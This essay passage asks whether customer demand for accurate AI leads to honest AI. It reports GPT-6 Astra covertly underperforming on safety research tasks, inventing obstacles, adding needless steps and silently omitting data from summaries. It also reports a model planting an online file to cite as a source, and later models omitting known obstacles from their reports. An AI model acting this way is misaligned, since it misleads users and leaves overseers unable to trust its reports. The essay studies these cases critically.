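Some behavior in practice is consistent with this. Charlotin says AI errors persist in court because AI is "just too good — but not perfect", according to KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). The Straits Times reports that the Louisiana lawyer asked Claude to repair a draft it had already gotten wrong, and believed the corrected version was accurate. The judge then found seven false or misrepresented quotations in it. Many programmers in Sonar's survey admitted that they didn't always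 check AI code before using it.

Features that make checking easier may also lead people to check less. Farzi and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust in AI summaries and reduced the time they spent editing. The experts may have found errors faster or looked for fewer of them. Joe Patrice, an editor at the legal website Above the Law, told KIOS that agents which do a whole legal job will make matters worse, because mistakes happen in steps the lawyer no longer sees.

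These observations don't show that people check less because their tools have improved, since time pressure or carelessness would produce much the same behavior. A law firm could test this by giving two groups of lawyers tools with different error rates for several months, then planting the same ten misattributions in every lawyer's next brief. If the lawyers with the more accurate tool caught fewer of them, less careful checking would be offsetting some of the gain in accuracy.

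### Work that a model quietly left undone

Fewer errors in a finished product don't show that a model is honest about how it did the work. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had been doing worse work on AI safety research without telling its users. In August, OpenAI researchers had noticed that the model added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project, on testing models for sabotage, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

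IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes a test in which OpenAI staff prepared pairs of coding tasks with identical technical content, changing only the names, comments and documentation. One version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research, which aims to make models more able. Staff used a hidden list of criteria to score how much of the work the model completed. Astra met about 10% of the criteria in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

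OpenAI then removed various runs to see what accounted for the six-point gap:

| Runs included | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 points |
| Without explicit refusals | 5 points |
| Also without runs where the written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also without runs where the reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Most of the gap therefore came from runs in which Astra neither refused nor wrote down a decision to hold back. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that its monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment in most of the sessions staff had complained about. Ethical doubt was correlated with poor performance, although this doesn't prove the doubt caused it.

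OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research as part of a plan. OpenAI's simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious, and telling it to be careful made the gap 50% larger. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon compared the behaviour to discomfort with training other models to break their safeguards. The AI researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would simply tell the user that it didn't want to help.

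Nanda's reply is the one that matters for honesty, because the user is misled whatever the motive. In one case, a researcher asked Astra to export data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary. Such a summary could be true in every sentence and still mislead the researcher about what was in the file. The reports of invented obstacles were worse because they were false.

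The episode gives some support to the view that demanding users matter. OpenAI's researchers were using Astra for their own work, knew what good progress looked like, and had another model to compare it with. A customer with less expertise and only one tool would probably have concluded that the job was hard. In the researchers' everyday coding requests, Astra's reasoning showed a decision to withhold help silently in 0.25% of safety tasks and 0.11% of capabilities tasks. These may be underestimates, since the same shortfall appeared in runs that showed no such decision. Few customers could detect something that happens once in 400 or 900 requests.

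OpenAI traced the growth of the gap to reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good results. The gap rose from close to zero to six points during this stage. In some tests, one of the automatic graders scored silent withholding higher than an open refusal or complete work. OpenAI couldn't establish that the grader caused the behaviour. If it did, the cause would resemble that of test-gaming, since the model would have been rewarded more for concealing a shortfall than for admitting it.

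### Does demand for accuracy lead to honesty?

People who accept all this evidence can still disagree about whether accuracy that customers pay for counts as progress on honesty. Optimists argue that the two converge. A firm that gives an agent a week of work can't inspect every step, so it needs a truthful account of what the agent did and where it got stuck. False accounts eventually lead to failed projects. A developer could try to train a model to be candid only where customers might catch a false statement, but the developer would have to know where that is, and general candour may well be easier to train. Levitz makes a similar argument about bias.

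A more cautious answer is that customers pay for useful tools and for some of the methods that honesty requires, but not for applying those methods where nobody can check the result. Law firms want links to sources, and programmers want logs. Developers can use the same technology to study what a model conceals, but they need another reason to do so, such as concern about safety, fear of scandal or a legal duty. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), for example, describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models to reason about rules against deception before acting. In tests, the rate at which one of them, o3, withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13% to 0.4%, though some of the improvement may have come from o3 recognising the tests. OpenAI's later use of the method, if any, didn't prevent Astra's behaviour.

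Pessimists expect customer demand to produce models that look right whether or not they are. If a developer rewards whatever passes a check, training favours both correct answers and errors that the check misses. A stricter check removes some of those errors and leaves the ones that are hardest to detect. OpenAI compares the danger to a stock trader who breaks the law and hides the evidence. This trader looks as lawful as an honest one and earns more, so a client choosing by results would hire the dishonest trader.

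These views lead to different predictions:

| View | Errors that customers can't find | Models' reports on their own work |
|---|---|---|
| Demand leads to honesty | They fall about as fast as visible errors | They become more candid as customers hand over longer jobs |
| Demand pays for usefulness and methods | They fall where better models or a developer's own efforts reduce them, and otherwise persist | They improve mainly where a false report soon comes to light |
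| Demand trains models to look right | They become more numerous as visible errors fall | They become more convincing, while omissions become more common |

The HalluHard results count against the simple form of the pessimistic view, because unsupported content became rarer along with nonexistent sources. The disappearance of six findings on sycophancy and deception also counts against it. But a model can also get past a check by creating the source it cites. Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* describes a test in which an unreleased OpenAI model had to find the names of large lakes online. It obtained the answer another way, uploaded a file containing it to the internet, and cited the file. The source existed and supported the claim, so the answer would have passed both of HalluHard's checks. A single case from testing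 doesn't show that this is common, but it shows how a model can satisfy a demand for citations without providing independent evidence.

Programmers now get far fewer false summaries of failed sessions from Anthropic's models, which supports the view that customer checking produces honesty. Other evidence is harder to reconcile with that view. Mythos 5.1 still often used leaked answers without disclosing them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's own finding that its two latest models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released them anyway, at a time when business customers were providing a growing share of its revenue. If demand alone produced candour, its models' reports should have been getting more complete.

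OpenAI also cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, because the model had reportedly shown more deception than its predecessors in internal tests. Customers could not have caught this because they never received the model. OpenAI may have feared losing customers, which would fit the optimistic view, or it may have cared about safety for other reasons. Either way, the decision depended on OpenAI's willingness to run the tests and act on the results.

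The cautious view explains this mixed record best. Reports have improved most where a customer would soon discover a lie, and the record is uneven where discovery depends on the developer. The pessimistic view explains some failures, and may become more important as models get better at recognising tests. Researchers could compare these views by giving successive models long jobs that include a shortcut or omission no customer could detect, and recording how often each model discloses it. If disclosure rose steadily even at developers that didn't train for it, the optimists would have good evidence. If disclosure fell as the finished work improved, customers would be getting better work but less honest reports about it.
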